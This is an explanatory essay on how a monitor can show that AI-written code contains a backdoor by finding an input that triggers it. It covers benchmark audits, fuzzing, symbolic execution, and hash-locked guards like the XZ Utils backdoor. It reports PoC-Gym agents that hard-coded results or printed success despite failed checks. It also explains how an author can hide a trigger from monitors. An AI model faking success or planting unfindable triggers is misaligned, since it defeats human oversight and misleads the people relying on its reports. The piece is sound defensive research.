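Without the second factor, any crash would count. The median CyberGym project has about 387,000 lines of code, so an agent that sets out to trigger one bug may well hit another. If the input also crashes the fixed version, the crash probably has a cause that the repair did not touch. *CyberFactory* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to rule out inputs that crash for incidental reasons. The evaluation company Vals AI applies the same test to more recent vulnerabilities.

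Such stray crashes were common in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where agents produced 759 inputs that crashed the fixed version. Of these, 35 also crashed the latest version of the program, and the researchers traced them to nine vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. An input that scores 0 can therefore reveal a real defect, even though it doesn't support the accusation.

Unlike a reference solution, *F* can contain many errors, as long as it lacks the defect in question and otherwise matches *V*. A human who has no reference for a new program can often still make an *F* by removing the lines alleged to cause the defect.

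The formula shows only that some difference between *V* and *F* matters. If the developers fixed two bugs between the versions, an input that triggers either one will pass. If they fixed only part of a bug, an input that triggers the remaining part will crash both versions and fail.

### The November 2026 audit

Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, checked how often this happens. Each CyberGym task has a crash report from an input known to trigger the vulnerability. They took the defect behind that report as the target and examined whether the task's description, repair and program versions fit it. They separately examined whether an AI agent's inputs triggered it.

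They labelled 338 of the 1,507 tasks (22.4%) as inconsistent. In 205 of these, the fixed version still contains a defect that fits the description. For example, the developers of rawspeed, a library for decoding camera images, added a boundary check to the code for red and blue pixels but not to the matching code for green ones. In another 110 tasks, the description and the repair concern the same defect, but the crash report concerns a different one. The other 23 have a misleading description or an unrelated repair.

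For the second part, Ding and Wu used one complete run of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, with up to four hours per task. Its final inputs passed the CyberGym formula on 1,286 tasks, or 85.3%. The best result in the original 2025 paper was 22%, under different conditions. Ding and Wu judged that 1,187 of the 1,286 passing inputs triggered the target and 89 triggered a different defect. They could not judge the other 10 because the crashes left no usable sanitizer report. Counting only the inputs that hit the target lowers the pass rate to 78.8%.

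One of the 89 was an input for HarfBuzz, a library that arranges the characters of a font into text. The target was a fault in how the library reads certain substitution tables. GLM-5.3's input contained no such tables and instead triggered a different bug, which crashed the library in its code for another font format. The input passed because the fixed version happened to repair that bug too. It was good evidence of a real bug, but under the formula it counted as evidence of the target fault.

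The formula also rejected some inputs that did what the task required. Another 149 inputs crashed both versions, and Ding and Wu judged that 20 of them had triggered the target in the vulnerable version.

Comparing crash reports would not be enough, because one defect can produce different crashes. In one task, the program failed to reject a negative length. In the original 32-bit run, it tried to reserve 2 gigabytes and ran out of memory, while GLM-5.3's input made the sanitizer report a negative size. The same missing check explains both reports, though they look unrelated.

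The audit's own oracle is also open to question, as Ding and Wu acknowledge, because nobody has independently validated its verdicts on which defect each input triggered. A simple rule settled 782 cases by counting a passing input as a hit if its crash type and the first three relevant steps in its crash report matched the original. A language model judged almost all the rest. For the 338 labels, the same model assessed every task twice with the same instructions, so it could make the same mistake twice. Experts settled the 107 tasks on which its two assessments disagreed. Human reviewers then rechecked 90 of the other 1,400 and changed two labels, and the reported totals include those changes. Ding and Wu do not treat the low error rate in this sample as an upper limit.

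The inputs came from one model and one run, and the comparisons between task types don't control for difficulty. The agent saw the description but not the crash report, so where the two disagree, it was reasonable for the agent to trigger the defect in the description.

Better task descriptions would not remove the problem. Even in tasks where the audit found no inconsistencies, 39 of 1,052 passing inputs (3.7%) appeared to trigger a defect other than the target. A human checking a backdoor accusation can do better than the benchmark, because the monitor can flag specific lines and the human can then change only those. In the HarfBuzz case, the repair for the target did not change the code that crashed. A version with only that repair would still have crashed, making it obvious that the input had triggered a different defect.

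### Exploits that only print success

In CyberGym, the agent supplies a file and the benchmark's own software runs the accused program on it. *PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied a riskier arrangement in which the AI writes a program to demonstrate the vulnerability. Java libraries often need this because they do nothing until another program calls them.

The researchers gave AI agents 20 known vulnerabilities in Java projects. For each one, an agent had to write a program that exploited the flaw, checked for a visible effect such as a new file, and printed a success marker only if it found that effect. The system ran each attempt and returned feedback for up to ten rounds. An attempt passed at run time if the program finished normally and printed the marker.

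In a second setting, the agents also received traces, which are possible paths through the code from an attacker's input to a dangerous operation. In this setting, the program also had to reach the end of the given path. The researchers then reran the successful programs with a tool that records which lines execute, to check whether the programs had entered the code known to be vulnerable. The table shows the number of vulnerabilities out of 20.

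| Agent and model | No traces: passed at run time | No traces: reached the vulnerable code | With traces: passed at run time | With traces: reached the vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 17 | 8 | 13 | 9 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Codex, gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The smallest model, gpt-oss-20b, had the most apparent successes without traces and the fewest real ones. Across all 338 runs, 116 programs passed at run time but only 65 of them reached the vulnerable code, so 44% of the apparent successes were false.

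Gezgin and colleagues read the false successes and found that some programs attacked their own imitation of the vulnerable code. Others hard-coded the expected result or produced the expected file through an ordinary, permitted use of the library. One printed a success message even when its own check had failed. The agents had been explicitly told not to print the marker without checking, so such instructions are a poor substitute for an independent check.

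The models are from 2025, and newer ones may produce fewer false successes. The sample is also small and covers only Java. Traces seem to help, but the setting with traces changed both the agent's instructions and the test for success, so the study can't separate the effects of the two changes. Even the lower counts may be too high, because a program counted as reaching the vulnerable code if it executed any line of the vulnerable function, which a harmless call would also do.

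These failures are a good reason to use an exploit input instead of an exploit program whenever the accused code can accept an input. An input such as the number 354 cannot contain a fake `is_odd` or print a success message.

### Five conditions for a convincing run

The failures above suggest what a human should establish before accepting that a run shows what the monitor alleges. The list assumes that a single run can show the harm, which is not true of every harm.

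1. **The input is valid.** The human should settle this from the specification, or from rules about inputs that existed before the accusation. Otherwise the two sides can argue about validity after they have seen which answer suits them.

2. **The checker controls the environment.** The human should take the accused program from the project's own records and run it on a clean machine that the monitor cannot alter. A transcript from the accuser, like the one in the invented curl report, does not count as a run.

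3. **The result repeats.** Suppose a program fails in half of its runs for reasons unrelated to the accused lines. One failure with the lines in place, followed by one clean run without them, would then happen by chance a quarter of the time. Ten clean runs in a row would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

4. **Execution passes through the accused lines.** Standard tools can record which lines run. The payload has to be among them, because a guard usually runs whether or not its condition is true. Even `is_odd(5)` executes the line that compares the input with 354.

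5. **The failure disappears when the accused lines are removed.** Nothing else should change, and the program must still do its job, since deleting the whole function would also end the failure. Vals AI guards against this when it scores AI-written repairs, by comparing the repaired program with the maintainers' own version on hidden inputs.

*ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) gives the checker control of the environment. Its AI agents attack web applications that run on a separate machine. To test a claim that an attacker can read private files, the checker places a random secret in such a file and accepts the claim only if the agent returns the secret. The agent never decides whether its own attack worked. The system produced verified attacks for 10 of 25 known vulnerabilities. A planted secret can also confirm a backdoor that gives someone access, even if the program's normal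 output looks correct.

None of the conditions about the accused lines is enough on its own. Execution can pass through a line that has no effect on the result, and removing a line can end a failure that it did not cause, for instance if the line calls a library function and the fault is in the library. If the failure survives the removal, the program may contain a second copy of the same defect, as in many of CyberGym's incomplete repairs, or the monitor may have accused the wrong lines. In either case, the program is still wrong on a valid input.

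The table applies the conditions to `is_odd(354)` and to one of PoC-Gym's false successes. That exploit concerned plexus-archiver, a Java library for packing and unpacking archives. A malicious archive could allegedly make the library write files outside the folder the user had chosen. The AI's program defined its own unpacking function with this flaw, used it on an archive and reported success.

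| Condition | `is_odd(354)` | The archive demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input | Yes, 354 is a whole number | Yes, the library has to cope with archives from strangers |
| Environment under the checker's control | Yes, in a new Python session with the function copied from the project | Yes, if the human runs it on a clean machine |
| Repeatable result | Yes, the function uses no clock or random numbers | Probably, since the agent's instructions ruled out randomness |
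| Execution through the accused lines | Yes, `return True` runs | No, the library's unpacking code never runs |
| Failure gone once the lines are removed | Yes, the result becomes False | No, the program would report success with a repaired library too |

For `is_odd`, removing the guard and the payload leaves exactly the reference solution, so the last condition is equivalent to the earlier differential check. The three original tests still pass.

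The archive demonstration would satisfy a careful person who checked only the first three conditions, because it runs on a clean machine, does the same thing every time and writes a file where no file should be. The human can expose it by asking the monitor for the archive alone and unpacking the archive directly with the library.

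## Finding the input when the trigger is rare

The exception in `is_odd` affects only one number, but anyone who reads the function finds it immediately. How rarely a backdoor fires and how hard its trigger is to find are different things. A version of the function with a larger constant makes the difference easy to measure:

```python
def is_odd_rare(x):
    if x == 305419896:    # guard
        return True       # payload
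    return x % 2 == 1
```

Here `x` is a 32-bit whole number, so it has about 4.3 billion possible values. The function returns the wrong answer for exactly one of them, 305,419,896, which is even.

### Five days of guessing

The crudest search is random testing, in which the monitor repeatedly picks a number at random and does a differential check on it. Each try has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of success, so the search takes about 4.3 billion tries on average. A tiny function can run a hundred million times a second, as assumed earlier, but a program that has to open files or start a database is much slower. At 10,000 runs a second, the average search takes about five days. Trying the numbers in order takes at most five days, because no number is repeated. With a 64-bit constant, either method could take tens of millions of years.

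The odds also depend on how the tester picks numbers. The original trigger, 354, is just as rare among 32-bit numbers, but a tester who counts up from 0 reaches it on the 355th try.

Suppose the monitor runs a million random tests and none of them fails. If the program fails on a share *q* of inputs, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The largest *q* that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of

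> (1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *q* ≈ 3 / *n*.

By the statistical rule of three, after a million clean tests the human can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3 in a million, provided the tests are independent and resemble the inputs the program will receive in use. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

The bound is correct for `is_odd_rare`, but it doesn't help. The true failure rate is thousands of times lower than 3 in a million, and a million random tests have only a 1 in 4,300 chance of hitting the trigger. If the human initially saw a 10% chance that the program contained a backdoor like this one, a million clean tests should lower that estimate only to 9.998%.

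If the exception were an accident, this might not matter. Someone who called the function on a thousand random numbers a day would get a wrong answer about once in 12,000 years. But an attacker who knows the number can make the function fail every time by sending it. The rule of three limits only the average failure rate over many inputs, so it gives no protection against someone who can choose the input that fails.

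More random testing is a poor remedy. Fifteen days of clean tests would bring the bound down to 1 in 4.3 billion, but one bad input could still remain. Trying every number in order would take five days and show whether a bad input exists.

### Feedback from each byte

Coverage-guided fuzzing improves on random testing by building on inputs that reach new parts of the code. The fuzzer adds markers to the program to record which parts run. It then changes a starting input slightly and runs the program on the result. If the changed input reaches new code, the fuzzer saves it and changes it further. Otherwise, it usually discards the input.

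This is no better than guessing on `is_odd_rare` as written. The comparison succeeds or fails as a whole, so the same lines run whether a guess is almost right or completely wrong.

The search becomes easy if the program compares one byte at a time. A byte is eight bits and holds a number from 0 to 255. The four bytes of 305,419,896 are 18, 52, 86 and 120, so the same function could look like this:

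```python
def is_odd_bytes(b):            # b holds the four bytes of x
    if b[0] == 18:
        if b[1] == 52:
            if b[2] == 86:
                if b[3] == 120:
                    return True     # payload
    return b[3] % 2 == 1        # the last byte decides whether x is odd
```

Starting from four zeros, the fuzzer tries different values for the first byte. When it reaches 18, the second `if` runs for the first time, so the fuzzer saves that input and moves on to the second byte. Each byte takes at most 256 tries, so all four take at most 1,024, or about a tenth of a second at 10,000 runs a second. Without the feedback, the fuzzer would have to find the right combination of all four bytes at once, out of about 4.3 billion. Real fuzzers are less orderly, but one that changes a random byte to a random value each time still needs only about 4,100 tries on average, which takes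 less than half a second.

Programmers seldom split a comparison into smaller ones themselves, but some fuzzers, such as AFL++, can do it automatically when they compile the program. A fuzzer can also record the two values that the program compares and copy the constant into its next input, so the constant's size hardly matters.

The feedback shows only that new code ran. The fuzzer still has to compare the answer for 305,419,896 with the reference to detect that it is wrong.

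### Solving for the trigger

Symbolic execution replaces guessing with algebra. On `is_odd_rare` it works as follows.

1. The tool gives `x` a symbol, α, instead of a number.
2. At the `if`, it follows both branches. The branch with the payload requires α = 305419896, and the other requires α ≠ 305419896. Such a requirement is a path condition.
3. It passes each path condition to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The solver returns 305,419,896 for the payload branch and any other number, perhaps 0, for the other.
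4. It runs the real function on these numbers, and a differential check shows that the first is an exploit input.

A 64-bit constant would take hardly any longer to find. A common variant, concolic testing, starts by running the function on an ordinary input. If that input is 0, the tool records the condition α ≠ 305419896, reverses it and uses the solver to find a number that makes the function take the other branch.

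| Method | Runs of `is_odd_rare` needed | Time at 10,000 runs a second |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | about 4.3 billion on average | about 5 days |
| Fuzzing, feedback only on the whole comparison | about 4.3 billion on average | about 5 days |
| Fuzzing, feedback on each byte | at most 1,024 | 0.1 seconds |
| Symbolic execution | 1 | almost none, plus the solver's time |
| Reading the code | 1 | almost none, plus the reader's time |

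*Hybrid Concolic Testing with Large Language Models for Guided Path Exploration* (Eslamimehr, 2026) describes two well-known weaknesses of symbolic execution. The first is path explosion. Every `if` can double the number of paths through a program, so 40 in a row can produce about a trillion paths. The second is that some conditions are hard to solve, including those that multiply unknowns together, use decimal fractions or manipulate text in complicated ways.

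A trigger can be common and still be hard for a solver to find. *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code* (Bouras and Mechtaev, 2026) uses the expression `(x * x + 6) % 97` as a simple example of difficult arithmetic. If a guard requires the result to be 42, two of every 97 whole numbers satisfy it. Random testing would find one in about 50 tries, while a solver may get stuck on the square and the remainder.

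### Logic bombs in 2017

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *On Benchmarking the Capability of Symbolic Execution Tools with Logic Bombs*, measured how often such difficulties defeat real tools. A logic bomb is code that runs only under a particular condition, so it has the same guard and payload structure as a planted backdoor. They wrote 62 small programs, each with a bomb whose guard poses one known difficulty, and gave three popular tools up to five minutes on each. angr triggered 21 of the 62 bombs, KLEE nine and Triton three. Raising the limit from one minute to five let angr trigger five more, but raising it to 30 minutes didn't help any of the tools trigger more.

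Many of these guards are easy to trigger with random inputs. One uses the input to pick a number from a list of five and fires if that number is 5, which happens when the input is the digit 4 or 9. Random digits would trigger it in about five tries, yet Triton failed on every bomb in that category.

Another bomb fires only if the operating system gives the program the process number 4096. All three tools failed because they did not treat the process number as an input. A monitor that found this guard would have to include the process number in the exploit input, as it would a clock reading.

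All three tools also failed on every bomb that involved loops or parallel threads, and on the two with cryptographic guards. Xu and colleagues point out that some failures come from missing engineering work, while others, such as those with loops, come from problems that are hard in theory, where tools can handle only the easier cases.

### What ghost code changed

By 2026, language models could make up for some of the solvers' limits. Bouras and Mechtaev's system, Gordian, uses KLEE and a solver for most of the work and a language model to write ghost code for the parts that the solver can't handle. Ghost code is extra code that helps people or tools analyse a program without changing what it does.

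Suppose the payload runs only if `(x * x + 6) % 97` equals 42 and `x` is greater than 20. Gordian first replaces the difficult expression with a new unknown, β, which leaves the solver two simple conditions, β = 42 and `x` > 20. The language model then writes a function that finds which values of `x` give a chosen value of β. The function tries 0 to 96 and finds that 6 and 91 both give 42. Only 91 is greater than 20, so Gordian runs the original program on 91 to confirm that the payload runs.

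When code can't run backwards, the model can write a simpler stand-in for it. For programs that build linked data structures, the model can list a few plausible shapes so that the solver doesn't have to consider every possible arrangement.

Bouras and Mechtaev tested Gordian on 53 logic bombs from the 2017 collection. KLEE alone triggered 32–40% of them, depending on the version. ConcoLLMic, a rival system that uses a language model to reason about paths, triggered 62–66%. Gordian triggered 45 to 50 bombs (84.9–94.3%), depending on the language model, and did best with Claude 3.7. It used about a tenth as much language-model text as ConcoLLMic. These percentages are not directly comparable with those from 2017, because the set of programs is smaller and each tool had up to 36 hours.

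The model's ghost code was often wrong. In a sample of 100 attempts to write a backwards function, 45 led to an input that reached the intended code, and 22 produced a function that ran but did not invert the original, even approximately. Such mistakes waste time and can make Gordian miss a real exploit input, but they can't produce a false one, because Gordian runs every candidate on the original program.

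The logic bombs are also tiny, at about 21 lines each. On four real programs that process structured text, such as the XML parser libexpat, Gordian ran at most 56% of the lines within its time limit, compared with 26% for KLEE alone. A payload in the lines Gordian didn't run would have gone unnoticed.

### Wrong programs without a guard

A language-model monitor can read a guard and copy the number from it, as a person would. Reading helps much less when the program's whole method is wrong and there is no guard to read.

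*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program meant to fill a bag with the most valuable set of items it can carry. The program always takes the item with the highest value per kilogram first. Suppose the bag holds 9 kg, and there is one item that weighs 7 kg and is worth $8, and three that each weigh 3 kg and are worth $3. The program takes the $8 item and has no room for anything else, but the three smaller items would have fitted and been worth $9 in total.

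No line in that program looks out of place. To break it, a monitor has to work out why the method can fail and then invent weights and prices that make it fail.

Sinha and colleagues tested language models on 324 wrong programs of this sort, which people had submitted to contests on the website Codeforces. They call the benchmark REFUTE. A model received the problem and the wrong program and had to write a script that prints a failing input. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded on about 9%, although Sinha and colleagues estimated that it could solve 48% of the same problems from scratch. (They calculated the 48% from its contest rating and did not test it on these problems.)

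Showing o3-mini a correct solution raised its success rate only from 8.6% to 9.3%, so knowing what a program should do is apparently not enough to see where it goes wrong.

A correct solution helped a model more when the model could use it to search for inputs. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a generator of random inputs and ran the correct solution and the program being tested on them until their outputs differed, which worked for 15.1% of the programs. When it had to write its own slow but simple solution instead, it succeeded on only 4%. Across the models, 35% of searches that relied on the model's own solution ended with an input that did not break the program, usually because that solution was wrong.

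REFUTE is harder than a random collection of wrong programs. Late in the selection, Sinha and colleagues had 403 programs. They removed 58 because random inputs broke them within a minute, even though the model that wrote the input generator had not seen the programs. They removed another 21 because their authors had deliberately added code that gives a wrong answer only when a particular, unlikely constant appears in the input. Contestants earn points for breaking other people's programs, so Sinha and colleagues suggest these additions may have been bait.

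The 21 planted failures are the closest match to `is_odd` in any of these studies. Random testing had not found them, but a human expert identified them by reading the code, and Sinha and colleagues describe the malicious parts as "quite overt". The remaining programs, which the best models mostly failed to break, were ordinary wrong solutions.

### From 9% to 65%

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, report much higher rates a year later. Their AI agent studies a wrong program, runs small experiments on it and then writes code that generates an input to break it. An attempt succeeds only if it meets three conditions:

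- the input obeys the rules of the problem,
- the standard solution passes on that input, and
- the accused program fails on it.

The agent broke 64.83% of the programs with DeepSeek V3.2, but only 23.76% with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off. Since the model was otherwise the same, this is good evidence that finding a failing input takes reasoning, not just knowledge of common bugs.

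The conditions are only as reliable as the software that checks them, so the agent first tries to make that software fail. The validator determines whether an input is allowed. The agent sends it forbidden inputs that look acceptable and allowed inputs that look strange, and repairs the validator if it misclassifies any of them. The checker determines whether an output is correct. The agent tests it similarly, with wrong outputs in the right format and correct outputs that differ from the standard one.

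The agent could also misjudge which answers are correct. Shi and colleagues therefore limit these tests to small inputs, make the agent write out its reasoning, and have a second model review the case before the checker changes. Human experts had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on hard problems. Experts also inspected 600 randomly chosen failing inputs and found that all were valid and broke their targets.

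Repairing the validator can make a set of tests look worse. On 1,000 problems that need a custom checker, the original tests rejected 82.18% of wrong programs. With the repaired validator, that fell to 82.08%, because a few of those programs had failed only on invalid inputs. Adding the agent's failing inputs and the repaired checker raised the rate to 96.05%.

The rise from 9% in REFUTE to 65% in CodeHacker exaggerates how much models improved. REFUTE includes only programs that give wrong answers and excludes those that random inputs can break quickly. It also favours programs that had passed every test the contest organisers wrote. CodeHacker's targets had passed a weaker set of tests but failed the official one, so at least one ordinary contest test was already known to break them. CodeHacker's agent also gets credit for crashes and for making a program run out of time or memory, which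 can be easier than causing a wrong answer. The agent has a dedicated stress-testing tool and several attempts with feedback.

### Models that solve and models that break

In *VIBEPASS*, Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026) compared the two skills more directly, using 173 faulty programs written by AI. They asked 12 models for a test consisting of an input and the correct output. On average, 86.4% of the inputs were valid, and 61.3% of the tests exposed the fault. The main difficulty was finding an input that exposed the fault. Models that found one could usually work out the correct output too.

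The table gives results for seven of the models. In the last column, the model was not told that the program had a fault and first had to determine whether it did.

| Model | Solved the problem | Exposed the fault when told there was one | Detected and exposed the fault unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1% | 68.8% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.9% | 63.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7% | 79.8% | 75.1% |
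| GPT-5.2 | 71.1% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.9% | 70.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.4% | 60.7% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 26.0% | 15.6% |
| Average of all 12 models | 63.1% | 61.3% | 49.9% |

Six of the 12 models were better at exposing faults than at solving the problems, and six were worse, so the wide gap in REFUTE does not appear here. The comparison is rough, because the solving rate counts each of the 76 problems once, while some problems have several faulty programs. These faults were probably also easier to expose than REFUTE's, since every faulty program failed at least a tenth of the official tests.

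The results also suggest that a monitor should search for an exploit input even when it sees nothing wrong. When models were told that a program they had misjudged on their own contained a fault, they exposed the fault in 33.6% of cases on average.

The latest results come from *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li et al., 2026), which tested whether models could judge a program, explain any fault and write a script that generates a failing input, all without seeing a reference solution. Claude Opus 4.8 found failing inputs for 75.69% of the faulty programs, and the best model in the comparison did so for 81.51%. Especially relevant to backdoors are 1,046 programs from the benchmark introduced in *Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou et al., 2026), which had passed all the standard tests until a person found an input that broke them. Opus 4.8 found failing inputs for 67.06% of these in a single attempt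 and without running any code.

Weaker models often judged a program faulty without finding an input that broke it. Qwen3.6-35B, working without tools, correctly called 87.57% of the programs in that group faulty but found breaking inputs for only 10.85%. All of the programs were faulty, so a model that called every program faulty would have scored 100% on the first measure.

Deng and colleagues ran into the same problem when they trained this model. They first rewarded it only for correct verdicts, on a set in which 85% of the programs were faulty. It almost stopped running tests, and its accuracy on new programs stayed below 60%. They then gave most of the reward for inputs that broke the program. With tools, the model broke 40.61% of faulty programs before training and 62.67% after.

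Three experienced contest programmers checked 400 of the trained model's explanations. Among programs that compiled, the model had produced a working input for 71.6% of those it explained correctly and 10.3% of those where its explanation was wrong or empty. A monitor can therefore explain a fault correctly and still fail to trigger it, or trigger a fault that it has explained wrongly or not at all.

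### Whether checking is easier than producing

A common hope for overseeing AI is that checking work is easier than producing it. This is true for a human who is given an exploit input, because they only have to run the code on it. But someone still has to find that input, which can be harder than writing a correct program.

In theory, finding an exploit input can be far harder than writing a correct program. In the earlier example of a program that evaluates a logic puzzle when it should always return False, the correct program is a single line, but finding an exploit input for the accused program means solving the puzzle. For the program that fills a bag, the exploit input is easier to find, since four items are enough to break it, while writing a program that always finds the best selection takes more thought.

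Sinha and colleagues concluded from REFUTE that finding errors can be harder for models than solving the problem correctly. That remains true of some models and programs, but Bansal and colleagues' results don't support it as a general rule. AI agents also now trigger most of the known vulnerabilities in CyberGym, which are in real software.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, argue that writing tests is harder to learn than writing code, because a useful test has to be correct and expose a mistake in a plausible program. Their tests include the expected output. A monitor's task is somewhat easier if the human has a reference solution, because the monitor then doesn't have to supply that output.

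When writing a correct program is easier than finding the input that triggers a suspected backdoor, someone who only wants safe code can ask a trusted programmer to rewrite the suspicious part. This removes the danger but doesn't show whether the original code had a backdoor, so it is less useful to someone deciding whether to keep using the AI that wrote the code.

These success rates come almost entirely from honest mistakes, so they are a poor guide to how often a monitor could trigger a planted backdoor. The 21 planted failures that Sinha and colleagues removed were easy to spot because their authors had not hidden the constant, but an author who wants to keep a trigger secret could hide it.

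## Triggers that only the author of the backdoor can produce

The author of a backdoor can keep its trigger secret just by knowing something the monitor doesn't, without being cleverer than the monitor.

*AI Control* assumed for its experiments that the reviewer could construct an exploit exactly when the code's author could, because GPT-4 filled both roles. This seems reasonable, since two models that are equally good at finding inputs that break a program should be able to find the same ones.

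Shubhorup Biswas objected that the author doesn't have to find the exploit input at all. The author can choose it first and then write the program around it. In a Python version of Biswas's example, the guard contains a hash of the trigger in place of the trigger itself:

```python
def is_odd_locked(x):
    if sha256(x) == Y:    # guard; Y is a fixed 256-bit value
        return True       # payload
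    return x % 2 == 1
```

SHA-256 is a hash function that turns an input of any length into a 256-bit value. Here `sha256` stands for a helper that applies it to the digits of `x`. A small change in the input produces a very different value. In hexadecimal, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" with 185f8db3.

The author picks a large even number, computes its hash in a tiny fraction of a second, and stores the result as `Y`. The number itself appears nowhere in the program.

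The monitor can see where the guard is, what the payload does and which hash the input must have. It lacks only the number, and no known method of recovering the number from `Y` is meaningfully faster than guessing. The author is no better at this than the monitor, so an author who forgot the number could not trigger the backdoor either.

*AI Control*'s definition excludes this case, because GPT-4 could not construct the exploit from the code. The assumption probably did little harm in the experiments, since a language model without tools is unlikely to carry out SHA-256's thousands of steps without a mistake. But current models can run code, so they can compute a hash with a single line.

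### How large the secret has to be

Biswas's original code doesn't quite keep its trigger secret. It is written in the style of C, where `x` would normally be a 32-bit integer with about 4.3 billion possible values. The monitor can copy the guard out of the program and hash every value. The table shows how long it takes to try every value of a secret on one computer that tests 10 million hashes a second and on a large cluster that tests 10 trillion.

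| Length of the secret | Possible values | One computer | Large cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 7 minutes | less than a millisecond |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 58,000 years | 21 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^24 years | 10^18 years |

These times assume that the author chose the secret at random. Even a long input is easy to find if most of it is predictable. For example, if the only unknown part is six lower-case letters, there are 309 million possibilities, and the single computer tries them all in 31 seconds.

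The original code's second problem is that it compares the hash with 354, which is not the hash of anything the author chose. There are 2^32 possible inputs and 2^256 possible hashes, so the chance that any input has the hash 354 is about 2^32 / 2^256, or 2^−224. The payload could almost certainly never run, and the function would be right about every number. In Biswas's explanation, the author does compute *y* from a real *x*, so the argument works if the code uses a larger range of inputs and a different constant.

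The monitor can't determine from `Y` alone whether it was computed from an actual number or made up. The two functions therefore look equally suspicious, even though only one can be used as a backdoor.

The behavioural definition doesn't separate them either. Python integers can be any length, so infinitely many inputs share 2^256 hashes, and some even number almost certainly matches any given `Y`. A function with a made-up constant would then contain a backdoor by definition, even though nobody will ever find the input that triggers it. The definition doesn't include whether somebody knows a matching input, which is what makes a locked guard dangerous.

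Biswas concluded that it should be possible to confidently call code backdoored without constructing an exploit. Citing Rice's theorem, Biswas suggested sorting programs into definitely safe, definitely backdoored and suspicious. The conclusion is sound, but Rice's theorem doesn't explain why `is_odd_locked` is difficult, since the monitor needs to judge only this one program. If `x` can have at most 256 bits, the only obstacle is the time needed to try every input.

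The monitor might also obtain the number without reversing the hash. The author must have had it to compute `Y`. If the author is an AI and its operator records the commands it runs, the record may include the number. Anyone who later uses the trigger has to send it to the program, so a log of the program's inputs would contain a working exploit input.

### One-way functions

If *f*(*x*) = *y*, then *x* is a preimage of *y*. A one-way function is easy to compute, but finding a preimage of its output is hard. More exactly, *f* is one-way if it can run in polynomial time and, for every polynomial-time algorithm *A* and every fixed number *c*,

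> Pr[ *f*(*A*(*f*(*x*))) = *f*(*x*) ] < 1 / *n*^*c*

once *n*, the length of *x*, is large enough. Here Pr is the probability when *x* is chosen at random. The algorithm sees only *f*(*x*), may make random choices of its own, and succeeds if it finds any preimage, whether or not it is the original *x*.

Multiplying two large primes is probably a function of this kind. Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 is easier than factoring 8,051, and the difference in difficulty grows quickly as the primes get longer.

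The definition needs *x* to be chosen at random because a problem can be hard in the worst case and still be easy in almost every case that comes up. A backdoor's author needs a function that is hard to reverse for practically any secret.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P and NP are different, because a preimage is easy to check, and if P equalled NP it would be easy to find. The reverse isn't known to hold, since P and NP could differ because of a few very hard cases while typical cases remain easy.

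The definition also concerns what happens as inputs grow, so it doesn't strictly apply to SHA-256, whose output is always 256 bits long. Confidence in SHA-256 comes from years of failed attacks. In a joint statement on cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) describe this as normal for the field, where systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them".

The search methods that find rare triggers don't help much here. A fuzzer gets no feedback from a nearly correct guess, because the hash of that guess is no closer to `Y` than the hash of any other wrong guess. A constraint solver has to work backwards through the whole hash calculation, and Gordian's language model would have to write code that inverts SHA-256, which nobody knows how to do.

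### The XZ Utils backdoor

In 2024, a backdoor that only its author could trigger was discovered in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. According to CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*, one or more attackers spent several years becoming maintainers of the project, which let them publish new versions. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained the backdoor and reached several Linux distributions, including Fedora, Debian and openSUSE, before its discovery on March 28. It was apparently meant to let the attackers run commands on other people's machines through sshd, the program that accepts remote logins.

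The XZ backdoor required a digital signature, which a private key produces and a matching public key checks. Computing the public key from the private one is easy, but the reverse is practically impossible, so the pair depends on a one-way function, as a hash guard does. The backdoor contained only a public key. According to JFrog's *XZ backdoor attack CVE-2024-3094*, only an attacker with one specific private key could use the backdoor, and the attacker's commands ran before the login step.

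Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor without an exploit input, which nobody but its author had. He investigated because remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. Linux distributors withdrew the two affected versions without waiting for anyone to trigger the backdoor.

A security researcher then demonstrated the payload by replacing the public key in the library with one from a key pair the researcher had created. With the matching private key, the researcher could run commands on a test server without logging in. The researcher also released a fake vulnerable server that would record any attempt to use the backdoor. Such a recording could have supplied the missing exploit input, but only if the attackers had tried to use the backdoor on a fake server.

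The main evidence in this case was what the code did, not the key. A compression library has no reason to intercept logins, look for a particular key or run a stranger's commands, so anyone who understood the code could see that it didn't belong there.

### Two constants in a random number generator

Dual_EC_DRBG was harder to judge because every part of it had a legitimate purpose. It is a random number generator that the US agency NIST published as a standard in 2006. Programs use random numbers to create secret keys, so someone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

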